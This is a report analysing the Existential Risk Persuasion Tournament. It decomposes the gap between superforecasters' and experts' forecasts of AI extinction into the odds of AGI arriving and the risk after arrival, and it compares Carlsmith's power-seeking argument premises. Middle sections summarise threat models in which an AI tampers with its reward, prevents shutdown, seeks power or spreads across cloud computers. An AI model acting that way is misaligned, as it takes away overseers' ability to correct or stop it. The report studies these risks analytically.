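# How much of the superforecaster–expert gap on AI extinction risk comes from whether advanced AI arrives, and how much from the risk once it does

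## The tournament, the two groups and the arithmetic of the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting competition about threats to human survival, from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear war, disease, artificial intelligence (AI) or natural causes would lead to human extinction, or to lesser disasters, by dates up to 2100. About half of them were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. The rest were experts on one or another of the risks.

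At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The superforecasters may have thought very capable AI was less likely to exist this century, or they may have expected it to arrive but thought it would be less dangerous. The figures fit either explanation or a mixture of the two. Which explanation is right matters because it affects what evidence should change a forecaster's mind. A year of rapid technical progress should move someone who doubts that advanced AI is coming much more than someone who already expects it and trusts people to keep it under control.

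### Who took part

Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the superforecasters were selected from participants in Tetlock's earlier research, who had spent a year or two answering questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Their accuracy on such questions persists over time, but the questions resolve within about two years, and nobody has yet tested the same people over decades.

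The organisers looked for experts partly through an open call, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among its main concerns. The call was open to people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts then classified the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

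That last detail comes from a footnote in the full tournament report, which a reader quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Other readers there noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating existential risks on top of a job, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues. According to the report, the experts are not a representative sample. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more concerned about AI than most, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

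Published accounts also differ on the headcount. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, 169 forecasters in all. But the tables in the same post show AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, which is impossible if only 80 took part. The institute's own page on the tournament correctly lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The 80 experts cover every field. Only 30 of them answered as AI experts on catastrophe and 29 on extinction, so the 3% is the median of 29 forecasts.

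### Four stages, and a way to score the year 2100

Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59 questions in total. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from a nuisance to human extinction. They defined AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the population below 5,000, and AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years.

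In the first stage, each person forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked for revised forecasts. In the third stage, they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams so that each group had to consider the other's arguments. Finally, each team saw the other teams' conclusions and could revise its forecasts again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total, and the organisers awarded prizes for good rationales. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

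Ordinary tournaments reward people for accurate forecasts, which does not work for questions about extinction by 2100. Nobody can score those forecasts now, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to receive a reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the XPT opened, that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters gave that outcome 99.62% and the experts 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03 (this report's calculation).

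For every date after 2030 the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The organisers could check the predictions about others as soon as the tournament closed, and they paid participants for getting those right. For example, a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.1% and guessed that the experts would say 3% would earn money if the 3% was close, but nothing directly for the 0.1%. The hope is that people who judge others' views well also judge the world well. Hadshar cites some evidence that the two skills go together over short periods, but none that they do over long ones.

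Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. It is therefore not obvious how much weight to give the finding that the best scorers in both groups gave lower risks than their peers. A firmer test has to wait for the questions that resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes using them to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

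### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payment for good arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

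Participants gave more mundane reasons. McCluskey, whose account Scott Alexander quotes at length in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), thought 59 questions spread the effort too thinly. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's estimate), such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Other participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered waiting more than a week for replies, on teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

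The evidence so far suggests that thin debate doesn't explain the whole gap. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, most kept their forecasts. In a smaller follow-up, people from the two camps spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI alone. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants came to understand one another's arguments but still barely converged. The gap therefore looks like a settled difference of opinion.

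### The gap as a difference and as a ratio

Hadshar gives these medians for the two AI questions.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

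The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, the highest figure they gave for any single cause and about five times their figure for nuclear war. The AI figures are different from a more widely quoted pair, 6% and 1%, which are the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from all causes together. Karger once gives that pair as the AI figures in the interview.

The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 is 2.6 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', or about 8 times as high. These and the other differences and ratios below are this report's calculations from the published medians. The two measures can suggest opposite trends. The groups seem to move apart if measured by the difference, which grows from 0.02 points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but closer together if measured by the ratio, which falls from 200 for 2030 to about 37 for 2050 and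 8 for 2100. The 200 deserves little weight because it rests on a superforecaster median of one in a million, and Karger says researchers do not know how to elicit probabilities that low. The trend in the ratio is still informative, because it reflects the superforecasters' expectation that more of the risk would come after 2050. Their figure for 2050 is about 8% of their figure for 2100, while the experts' is more than a third of theirs.

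The comparison with nuclear war also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. The institute's announcement describes the groups as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and most similar on nuclear war. For extinction by 2100 from nuclear war, the nuclear experts gave about 0.5% and the superforecasters 0.074%. The difference is roughly 0.4 points, a sixth of the gap on AI, but the ratio is about 7, almost the same as on AI. Experts' forecasts were not much higher than superforecasters' on every subject, though the ratios alone might suggest they were. On extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where geological history supplies a base rate, the two groups gave virtually the same answer, about 0.004%.

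A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should look at the gap in percentage points, because expected deaths scale with it. Ratios are better for finding where a disagreement comes from, because a small probability is usually the product of the probabilities of several steps, and the ratio between two such products is the product of the ratios at each step. Dividing each group's extinction figure in the table by its catastrophe figure gives the rough chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This is approximate because the ratio of two group medians may differ from the ratio a typical member had in mind. The groups differ by a factor of 5.6 on catastrophe and 1.4 on the step from catastrophe to extinction, which multiply to give the headline factor of about 8. Most of the disagreement is therefore about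 how likely an AI catastrophe is, and little of it comes from doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors.

### Arrival and risk after arrival

The split between arrival and danger works in the same way, with one extra term. There are two routes by which AI could cause extinction. Advanced AI may arrive and then cause it, or advanced AI may never arrive and some weaker system may cause it anyway, for instance by helping terrorists to build a biological weapon. The total probability is the chance of arrival times the risk given arrival, plus the chance of no arrival times the risk in that case. With E for extinction and A for arrival, and a vertical bar for "given that", this is the law of total probability:

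P(E) = P(A)·P(E|A) + P(not A)·P(E|not A)

Most people who think advanced AI is the danger take the last term to be close to zero, which makes P(E) roughly P(A) times P(E|A). A single estimate of P(E) from each group isn't enough to determine both P(A) and P(E|A). The rows below use invented values for these two probabilities, and every row reproduces the published medians.

| Where the groups differ (invented beliefs) | Superforecaster: arrival × risk given arrival | AI expert: arrival × risk given arrival |
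|---|---|---|
| Only on risk after arrival | 75% × 0.51% = 0.38% | 75% × 4% = 3% |
| Only on arrival | 9.5% × 4% = 0.38% | 75% × 4% = 3% |
| On both | 38% × 1% = 0.38% | 75% × 4% = 3% |

In the row where the expert and the superforecaster differ on both arrival and the risk after it, even full knowledge of their beliefs does not give a single answer, because the split depends on how the gap is measured. If it is measured as a ratio, the expert's chance of arrival is about twice the superforecaster's and the expert's risk given arrival is four times as high, which makes the expert's overall risk about eight times as high. Eight is three doublings, one from arrival and two from the risk after it, so arrival accounts for about one third of the gap and the risk after it for about two thirds.

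In percentage points, arrival's share of the gap depends on which belief is changed first. Raising only the superforecaster's chance of arrival to the expert's 75% lifts the total risk from 0.38% to 0.75%, so arrival accounts for 0.37 of the 2.62 points, or 14%. If the risk given arrival is raised to the expert's level first, the total becomes 1.52%, and raising the chance of arrival then adds the remaining 1.48 points, or 56%. The two results differ by 1.11 points, which appear only when both beliefs change, and there is no arithmetical reason to assign them to either belief. Any share stated for arrival therefore depends on the choice of measure and, if the measure is percentage points, on the order.

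The real data complicate this further in two ways. The law holds for one forecaster's probabilities but need not hold for group medians, since the forecaster with the median view on arrival may not be the one with the median view on risk. Both probabilities also cover events only up to a set date. If advanced AI arrives in 2095, it has five years to cause extinction before the forecast closes, so a low P(E|A) can mean that a person thinks the technology is safe, expects it late, or expects its effects to build slowly.

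### Four answers

During the tournament, the organisers asked when advanced AI would arrive, but not how likely extinction would be once it had. They asked participants conditional questions of that kind in a later survey. The answers, together with other forecasts and the written arguments, have supported four different accounts of the gap.

The most common account attributes the gap to the conditional component, the risk once advanced AI exists. Alexander reads the results this way because most participants in both groups expected human-level AI by 2100, but the groups disagreed about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. The later survey seems to support this reading. When told to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human labour in all areas) by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median only to 1%, while the experts' median was 6%.

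McCluskey gave more weight to the arrival component, guessing that roughly half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. Many of the superforecasters he argued with saw the recent progress as another round of hype. The median dates for an advanced system, 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, seem too close together to explain half the disagreement, but they depend heavily on what counts as advanced.

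A third possible explanation is that, once powerful AI arrives, the sceptics expect serious harm to develop too slowly to show up in a forecast for this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 follow-up suggests this, because sceptics and worried experts agreed that powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, and their estimates of serious harm over a thousand years were close.

The last answer is that the gap has no exact split. On this view, the samples are too small, the probabilities too low and the definitions too loose to divide the gap into percentages using the published medians. The medians can support, at most, a judgement about which component is larger.

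## The case that most of the gap lies in risk after AGI arrives

The conditional questions come from the organisers' postmortem survey, which most participants answered between November 2022 and February 2023. They received no payment for accuracy and answered alone, without the team discussion behind their earlier forecasts. Some presumably answered after trying ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November, whereas their forecasts of the total risk dated from October or earlier. Even so, the survey is the most direct evidence of how the tournament's participants divided the risk between AGI's arrival and what follows.

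The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that powers a comparably profound transformation, economic or otherwise. Hadshar gives the medians for extinction, and Hadshar's companion post on timelines gives those for arrival. The ratios are this report's calculations, and so are the products, differences and shares in the rest of this section.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
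|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% (n=78) | 20% (n=23) | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| AI extinction by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% (n=21) | 8.9 |

The figures in the last row are lower than the headline medians of 0.38% and 3% because they cover only the tournament forecasts of people who later answered the survey.

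Even without a decomposition of the gap, the median forecasts point to disagreement about the risk after AGI arrives. If the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median extinction risk would rise from 0.225% to 1%. That is still half the AI experts' unconditional median of 2%, which the experts gave while thinking that AGI by 2070 was only 20% likely. If the groups disagreed only about arrival, assuming it would bring their forecasts together. The ratio between their medians does fall from 8.9 to 6, but the difference grows from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

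The two groups were also fairly close on whether AGI would arrive. Both thought AGI by 2070 was unlikely, and the AI experts were less confident of it than the tournament's experts as a whole, whose median was 25% (n=59). Despite their 3% forecast for AI extinction risk, most of the AI experts were not convinced that AGI, on this definition, was coming soon.

### Multiplying the two estimates

The simplest way to divide the gap is to multiply each group's chance of arrival by its risk given arrival:

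- Superforecasters: 13% × 1% = 0.13%
- AI experts: 20% × 6% = 1.2%

The experts' probability that AGI arrives, multiplied by their risk estimate if it does, is about 9.2 times the same product for the superforecasters. That is close to the ratio of 8.9 between the two groups' unconditional forecasts. The 9.2 comes from multiplying a ratio of 1.54 for arrival by a ratio of 6 for the risk after it.

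On a logarithmic scale, the factor of 1.54 for whether AGI arrives is 0.62 doublings, and the factor of 6 for the risk after it arrives is 2.58 doublings. Of the total gap of 3.21 doublings, arrival therefore accounts for about 19% and the risk after arrival for about 81%.

That result would hold even if the arrival figures were fairly far off. For arrival to explain half of the ratio, the groups would have to differ by a factor of 6 on arrival as well. If the experts stayed at 20%, the superforecasters would have to be at about 3%, and if the superforecasters stayed at 13%, the experts would have to be at 78%. Neither figure is near that group's median for AGI, though the gap on arrival was wider for the survey's alternative question about transformative AI, which is defined by economic growth.

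The result is more sensitive to the deadline for extinction. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate of the risk given AGI, from 1% to 3%, but raises the experts' only from 6% to 7%. Multiplying these by the same arrival probabilities as before gives 0.39% and 1.4%, a ratio of 3.6. Arrival's share of that ratio rises to about a third because the two groups now disagree less about the risk after AGI arrives.

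Some of the sixfold difference comes from timing. An AGI built in 2070 has 30 years to cause extinction before a 2100 deadline, and the superforecasters seem to have put about two thirds of their risk between 2100 and 2200. But even with a 2200 deadline, which gives that AGI 130 years, their figure was less than half the experts', so timing up to 2200 does not explain the whole difference.

### Changing one belief at a time

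Arrival's share of the gap in percentage points again depends on which belief changes first. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' chance of arrival but kept their own view of the danger, their product would rise from 0.13% to 0.20%, so arrival would account for 0.07 of the 1.07 points, or about 7% of the gap. If they adopted the experts' view of the danger first, their product would rise to 0.78%, and changing the chance of arrival afterwards would add the remaining 0.42 points, or about 39% of the gap.

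The order matters because a higher chance of arrival adds more risk when arrival is more dangerous. With no reason to prefer either order, one can average the two results. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It attributes about 23% of the gap to arrival and about 77% to the risk after arrival. Arrival's share is close to the 19% from counting doublings, and it is well short of half even in the order that makes it larger.

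### The worlds without AGI by 2070

Both methods leave out the risk from futures in which AGI has not arrived by 2070. The products, 0.13% and 1.2%, are only about 60% of the unconditional forecasts of 0.225% and 2%, and the rest of each group's risk must come from those futures.

The survey did not include a question about those futures, but rearranging the law of total probability gives an implied figure. With p for the chance of AGI by 2070, a for the risk given AGI by then, b for the risk without it, and R for the total risk by 2100:

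b = (R − p·a) / (1 − p)

For the superforecasters, b is (0.225% − 0.13%) / 0.87, or about 0.11%. For the AI experts, it is (2% − 1.2%) / 0.80, or 1.0%. Both groups therefore thought AI would be much less dangerous this century without AGI by 2070, but not harmless. The experts' figure is again about nine times the superforecasters'.

We now have three beliefs to replace instead of two, so there are six possible orders. The unconditional forecasts differ by 1.78 percentage points, and the table divides that gap among the three beliefs.

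| Source of the gap | Average over all orders | Range, depending on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 12% | 0% to 23% |
| Risk given AGI by 2070 | 46% | 37% to 56% |
| Risk without AGI by 2070 | 42% | 40% to 44% |

Arrival's share of the gap can fall to zero because two of the estimates happen to match. The superforecasters put the risk at 1% in worlds with AGI by 2070, and the experts put it at 1.0% in worlds without it. If the superforecasters first adopt the experts' figure for worlds without AGI, their risk is the same in both kinds of world, so changing their probability that AGI arrives doesn't change their overall risk.

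The 42% is harder to interpret because it mixes two kinds of future. In one, AGI never arrives this century and a weaker system causes extinction. One of the tournament's teams described how narrow AI might do this, by worsening existing dangers such as war, nuclear material and pathogens, or by failing inside systems everybody depends on, such as energy, food supply and finance. In the other, AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100 and causes extinction before the century ends. Any disagreement about the chance of AGI in those last 30 years is a disagreement about arrival, but the calculation counts it under "risk without AGI by 2070".

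If the whole 42% came from different estimates of the chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100, disagreement about whether AGI arrives would explain most of the total gap, about 54%. But the groups would then have to differ ninefold on that chance, although they differ by a factor of only 1.5 on the chance of AGI before 2070. They would also have to agree on how dangerous a late AGI would be, although they disagree sixfold about an early one.

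A more natural assumption is that the groups disagree about late AGI much as they do about early AGI. If their estimates of the risk given a late arrival also differ by a factor of 6, and weaker systems contribute little, the remaining factor is about 1.5, almost exactly the ratio of their odds for AGI by 2070. Under this assumption, averaging over the orders again shifts about 9 or 10 points of the 42% to arrival, bringing arrival's total share to about 21%.

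Another set of forecasts from the tournament itself also bears on late arrival. Some participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would affirm that AGI existed by various dates. Superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2050 and about 75% for 2100, while AI experts gave 46% and 87%. These figures imply that, if Bostrom had not affirmed AGI by 2050, superforecasters would give about a 68% chance that he would do so by 2100, and AI experts about 76%. The two groups therefore differ by much less than a factor of nine. This is weak support, however, because only five AI experts answered, and the high figures suggest that people found this standard much easier to meet than the one in the postmortem survey.

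### Whether AI could kill everyone

The numbers show where the two groups disagree, but the reasons are in the rationales that the tournament's teams wrote. Hadshar sorted these into arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Many teams included both superforecasters and experts, so an argument for a low forecast did not always come from a superforecaster, although superforecasters gave most of the low forecasts. The two central topics were whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people. The other four were AI's incentives, how suddenly it would emerge, whether it would be misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and how much power people would give it.

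Perhaps the most common argument for a low forecast of extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people is extremely difficult. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted groups that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. An AI at war with humanity would have little reason to hunt them down. Another team compared them to raccoons, which people do not exterminate because raccoons are no threat. Even a terrible bioweapon would not reach a completely isolated tribe.

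Participants with higher forecasts replied that extinction could be a side effect, in which case an AI would not need to hunt down survivors. For example, an AI that wanted to stop metal from corroding might remove oxygen from the atmosphere, or one that wanted to cool its servers might cool the planet. Either would kill people in the Sahara as well as in London. They added that AGI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, so listing the difficulties with known weapons proves little.

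The reply is a fair answer to the point about remote tribes, but it depends on an AI that can re-engineer the planet, which is a lot to assume for this century. More importantly, remoteness can't explain much of the gap between the groups, because most of their disagreement already appears in their forecasts for AI catastrophe, which could happen without harming any remote tribe.

Some teams applied the logistical argument to catastrophe too. One doubted that anybody could manufacture and release proteins or tiny machines designed to kill on the necessary scale. It thought that creating a new pathogen would take a lot of laboratory work, however intelligent the designer, because intelligence is different from the knowledge that experiments produce. It also doubted that an attacker could do this without help from the people it meant to kill. On the other side, participants mentioned attacks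 on supply chains, which COVID had just shown to be fragile, and the possibility of AI drawing countries into nuclear war. These would use weapons and weaknesses that already exist, so the doubts about laboratories and factories don't apply to them.

### Whether people would stop it

A second group of arguments concerned human resistance. One team argued that an AGI that had decided to kill everyone would first need to control semiconductor supplies, mines and robot factories, and that people would try to stop it meanwhile. The team listed the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan as powers that might act, separately or together. Another team thought AI might strengthen defence as well as attack, by making countermeasures to bioweapons easier to develop. One team thought forecasters tended to underestimate defence when they had no past cases to go by.

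This argument assumes a period in which the AI is already hostile but not yet strong enough to win. Participants who gave high forecasts doubted that this period would be long. They said an AGI could spread to the many cloud computers already connected to the internet without first building factories, and could improve its own algorithms to get more intelligence from the same machines. If merely quadrupling the size of an existing model produced an unexpectedly capable system, companies and governments might have made no preparations. Even the team that thought AI might help with countermeasures noted that antidotes and vaccines take time to produce.

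Sudden emergence was therefore important to several of the other arguments. The basic idea is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough at AI research designs a better version of itself, which then designs an even better one. One participant guessed that 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or equivalent progress in algorithms, would start this feedback loop. Others cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to, as evidence that new abilities can appear without warning.

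Hadshar records no arguments against a sudden emergence, but the superforecasters did not necessarily accept one. Several of the sceptical arguments depend on it not happening, including the argument that laboratory experiments would still be needed however fast an AI could think.

### Whether people would hand over control

Participants who gave low forecasts often thought an AI would never be in a position to do so much harm. One saw no reason to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, because missiles take long enough to arrive that deciding faster than a human brings no advantage, and a misread sensor could start a war. Others expected that a human would always have to approve dangerous decisions, or that governments would regulate AI once the danger was apparent. One suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws restricting them to safer kinds of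 research.

The replies mostly concerned competition and convenience. Militaries are looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and might wrongly believe that an AGI was less likely than a person to launch by mistake. Businesses and households would hand over decisions because machines made them more efficiently. On regulation, participants worried that companies would put short-term profit first, that people might dismiss such a strange threat, and that people already worried about car accidents and cancer would give little attention to a collective risk. Rules that nearly every developer followed could still fail, since one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

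Neither side had much direct evidence. The argument about nuclear weapons is good, but it covers only one route to disaster and assumes that officials will see the trade-off as clearly as the forecaster does. The point about the careless developer is strong only if one system could do enormous damage before anyone, including the owners of other advanced systems, could respond.

### Whether AI would want to harm people

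Some sceptics saw no reason for AI systems to have ill intent. One team wrote that if AIs took an interest in human affairs at all, they would be more likely to control people than destroy them, because people could be useful. And if AIs wanted resources, space has far more, and machines might have a natural advantage over humans there.

An AI expert on another team argued that AI could cause harm without malice. The argument starts with a system built to maximise a reward, a number that goes up when it does what its designers want. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would probably want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system could foresee that, and could protect its reward only by preventing people from interfering. The team added that the system might also need ever more computing power to keep increasing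 the number, and so might convert more and more of the surrounding matter into computers.

The observation about ill intent does not answer this argument, because the argument concerns a system that pursues only its reward. The observation about space better answers the part about resources, but not the part about shutdown, because the people who could switch the system off are on Earth. A sceptic would do better to question the argument's first steps, that designers would build a single-minded reward maximiser and that they would release it without having caught the tampering in weaker versions.

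Several participants took roughly that view. They expected breakthroughs from AI safety research because the field had become popular. They also thought developers could restrict each AI to a narrow job, build in fail-safes, or use some AIs to check on others. Participants with higher forecasts answered that safety research was falling behind the systems it was meant to make safe. They pointed out that forecasters in a separate tournament run by Hypermind had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety, though the team acknowledged that this was a single benchmark. Those with higher forecasts also feared that developers might get only a few attempts at making a very powerful system safe, and so couldn't learn from failures as engineers usually do.

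### Karger's account

Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, also places the main disagreement after arrival. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said that discussions of AI risk kept returning to three things: whether AI would share human values, how fast it would progress, and whether people would choose to deploy risky systems. Only the pace of progress is about arrival, and he saw "really remarkable agreement" on that. For instance, AI experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. He said people really disagreed about whether regulators would intervene and whether progress would bring risks.

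Karger warns that this account of the debates is a summary. Research assistants condensed about a million words on AI, and the arguments people wrote down may not be what determined their forecasts. He also cites the organisers' comparison of the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median forecasts on the short-run questions differed little. This fits the view that most of the gap lies in risk after AGI arrives, since people with very different fears expected much the same from the next few years. It doesn't rule out a disagreement about AGI's arrival in later decades, because a steady trend and an exponential one can look alike at the start.

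Karger also thought that differing forecasts of economic growth helped explain the gap. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. He suggests that a person can expect impressive AI and still expect society to adopt it gradually, under regulation, with no such jump in output and presumably less danger. The explanation is plausible, but the 25% figure is weakly supported. Among the AI experts who also answered the postmortem survey, only five had forecast growth in the tournament. Hadshar reports that when 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5%, against 3% for the superforecasters.

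The disagreement about what happens after AGI arrives may extend beyond AI. Karger noticed that people who worried about one of the tournament's risks tended to worry about the others, and wondered whether people simply differ on how fragile the world is. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a later summary of the interview, similarly says that sceptics expect gradual change, consider the world more resilient than worried experts do, and disagree with them about whether humanity can coordinate and regulate AI.

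Nuclear war offers a rough check on this idea, because nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and forecasters can't disagree about whether they will arrive. The nuclear experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was about 7 times the superforecasters', similar to the factor of 6 for AI when both groups assume AGI by 2070. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the experts on the two subjects were different people and probabilities below 0.1% are hard to estimate. But the nuclear gap shows that experts and superforecasters can differ this much about the risk from a technology that already exists.

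## Which steps of the power-seeking argument superforecasters reject

A forecaster who puts the risk after AGI's arrival at 1% might expect AI to be easy to control, or to escape control but do only limited harm. The tournament's organisers asked only for the overall risk, so their figures don't show which view a forecaster held. In another project, superforecasters gave a probability for each step of one written argument that advanced AI will end in catastrophe.

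Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers only the danger that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and people will permanently lose control to them. The reason to expect power-seeking is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that has more money and computers, and that nobody can switch off, can do more of whatever it is trying to do.

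### The six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and accurately represent what they would gain from power over people. Each premise describes something that happens by 2070 and assumes the earlier premises are true.

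1. **Timelines:** building APS systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. **Incentives:** people have strong reasons to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures:** some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
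5. **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anybody dies.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research, recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report and classed ten of them as AI experts. Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 for the work. The reviewers made their first forecasts alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4.

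Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published the medians from both rounds.

| Premise | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Carlsmith, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 65% |
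| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2070 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

By May 2022, before the superforecasters started, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though he left the report's six premise figures unchanged. He was unsure of all these numbers, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The superforecasters' 1% is therefore at the bottom of a range he considered plausible.

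### Where the two sets of answers part

In their final forecasts, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises and much lower probabilities to each of the last three. The figures below show how these differences affect the running product as each premise is added. They are this report's calculations from the superforecasters' May 2023 medians and Carlsmith's 2021 estimates.

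| All premises true up to and including | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 72% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 42% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | 10% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 0.2% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance that power-seeking AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The superforecasters think people are twice as likely to have the means and motive to build systems that are hard to align, but that such damage is less likely once they do. The large difference is at the next step, where Carlsmith gave humanity a 40% chance of losing power altogether if failures on that scale occur, and the superforecasters gave it 5%.

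This shows more precisely than the tournament's figures can where the gap over the risk once advanced AI arrives comes from. The superforecasters gave a 58% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build, so they were not assuming that developers would solve alignment. They mostly doubted that the resulting failures would grow until humans could no longer correct them.

If arrival means that APS systems are both feasible and worth building, the superforecasters gave it a 72% chance and Carlsmith gave it 52%, the opposite of what the usual account of the gap implies. If the superforecasters had used his 52%, their total risk estimate would be lower and the gap wider. Dividing each overall estimate by the chance of arrival gives a risk after arrival of about 1.4% for the superforecasters and 9.6% for Carlsmith. The ratio is about 7, close to the factor of 6 between the tournament's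 two groups when both assumed AGI by 2070.

The last line of the table needs some caution. The superforecasters' median answers for the steps multiply to 0.2%, while their median direct estimate was 1%, but the product of medians need not equal the median overall estimate. A chain of premises may also push individual answers down, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and may forget that each step assumes all the earlier ones. This problem is sometimes called the multiple-stage fallacy. One superforecaster's first-round answers multiply to about 0.4%, though that person put the overall risk at 15%. The forecaster may have made this mistake, or may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require all six premises.

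### From a trillion dollars to everything

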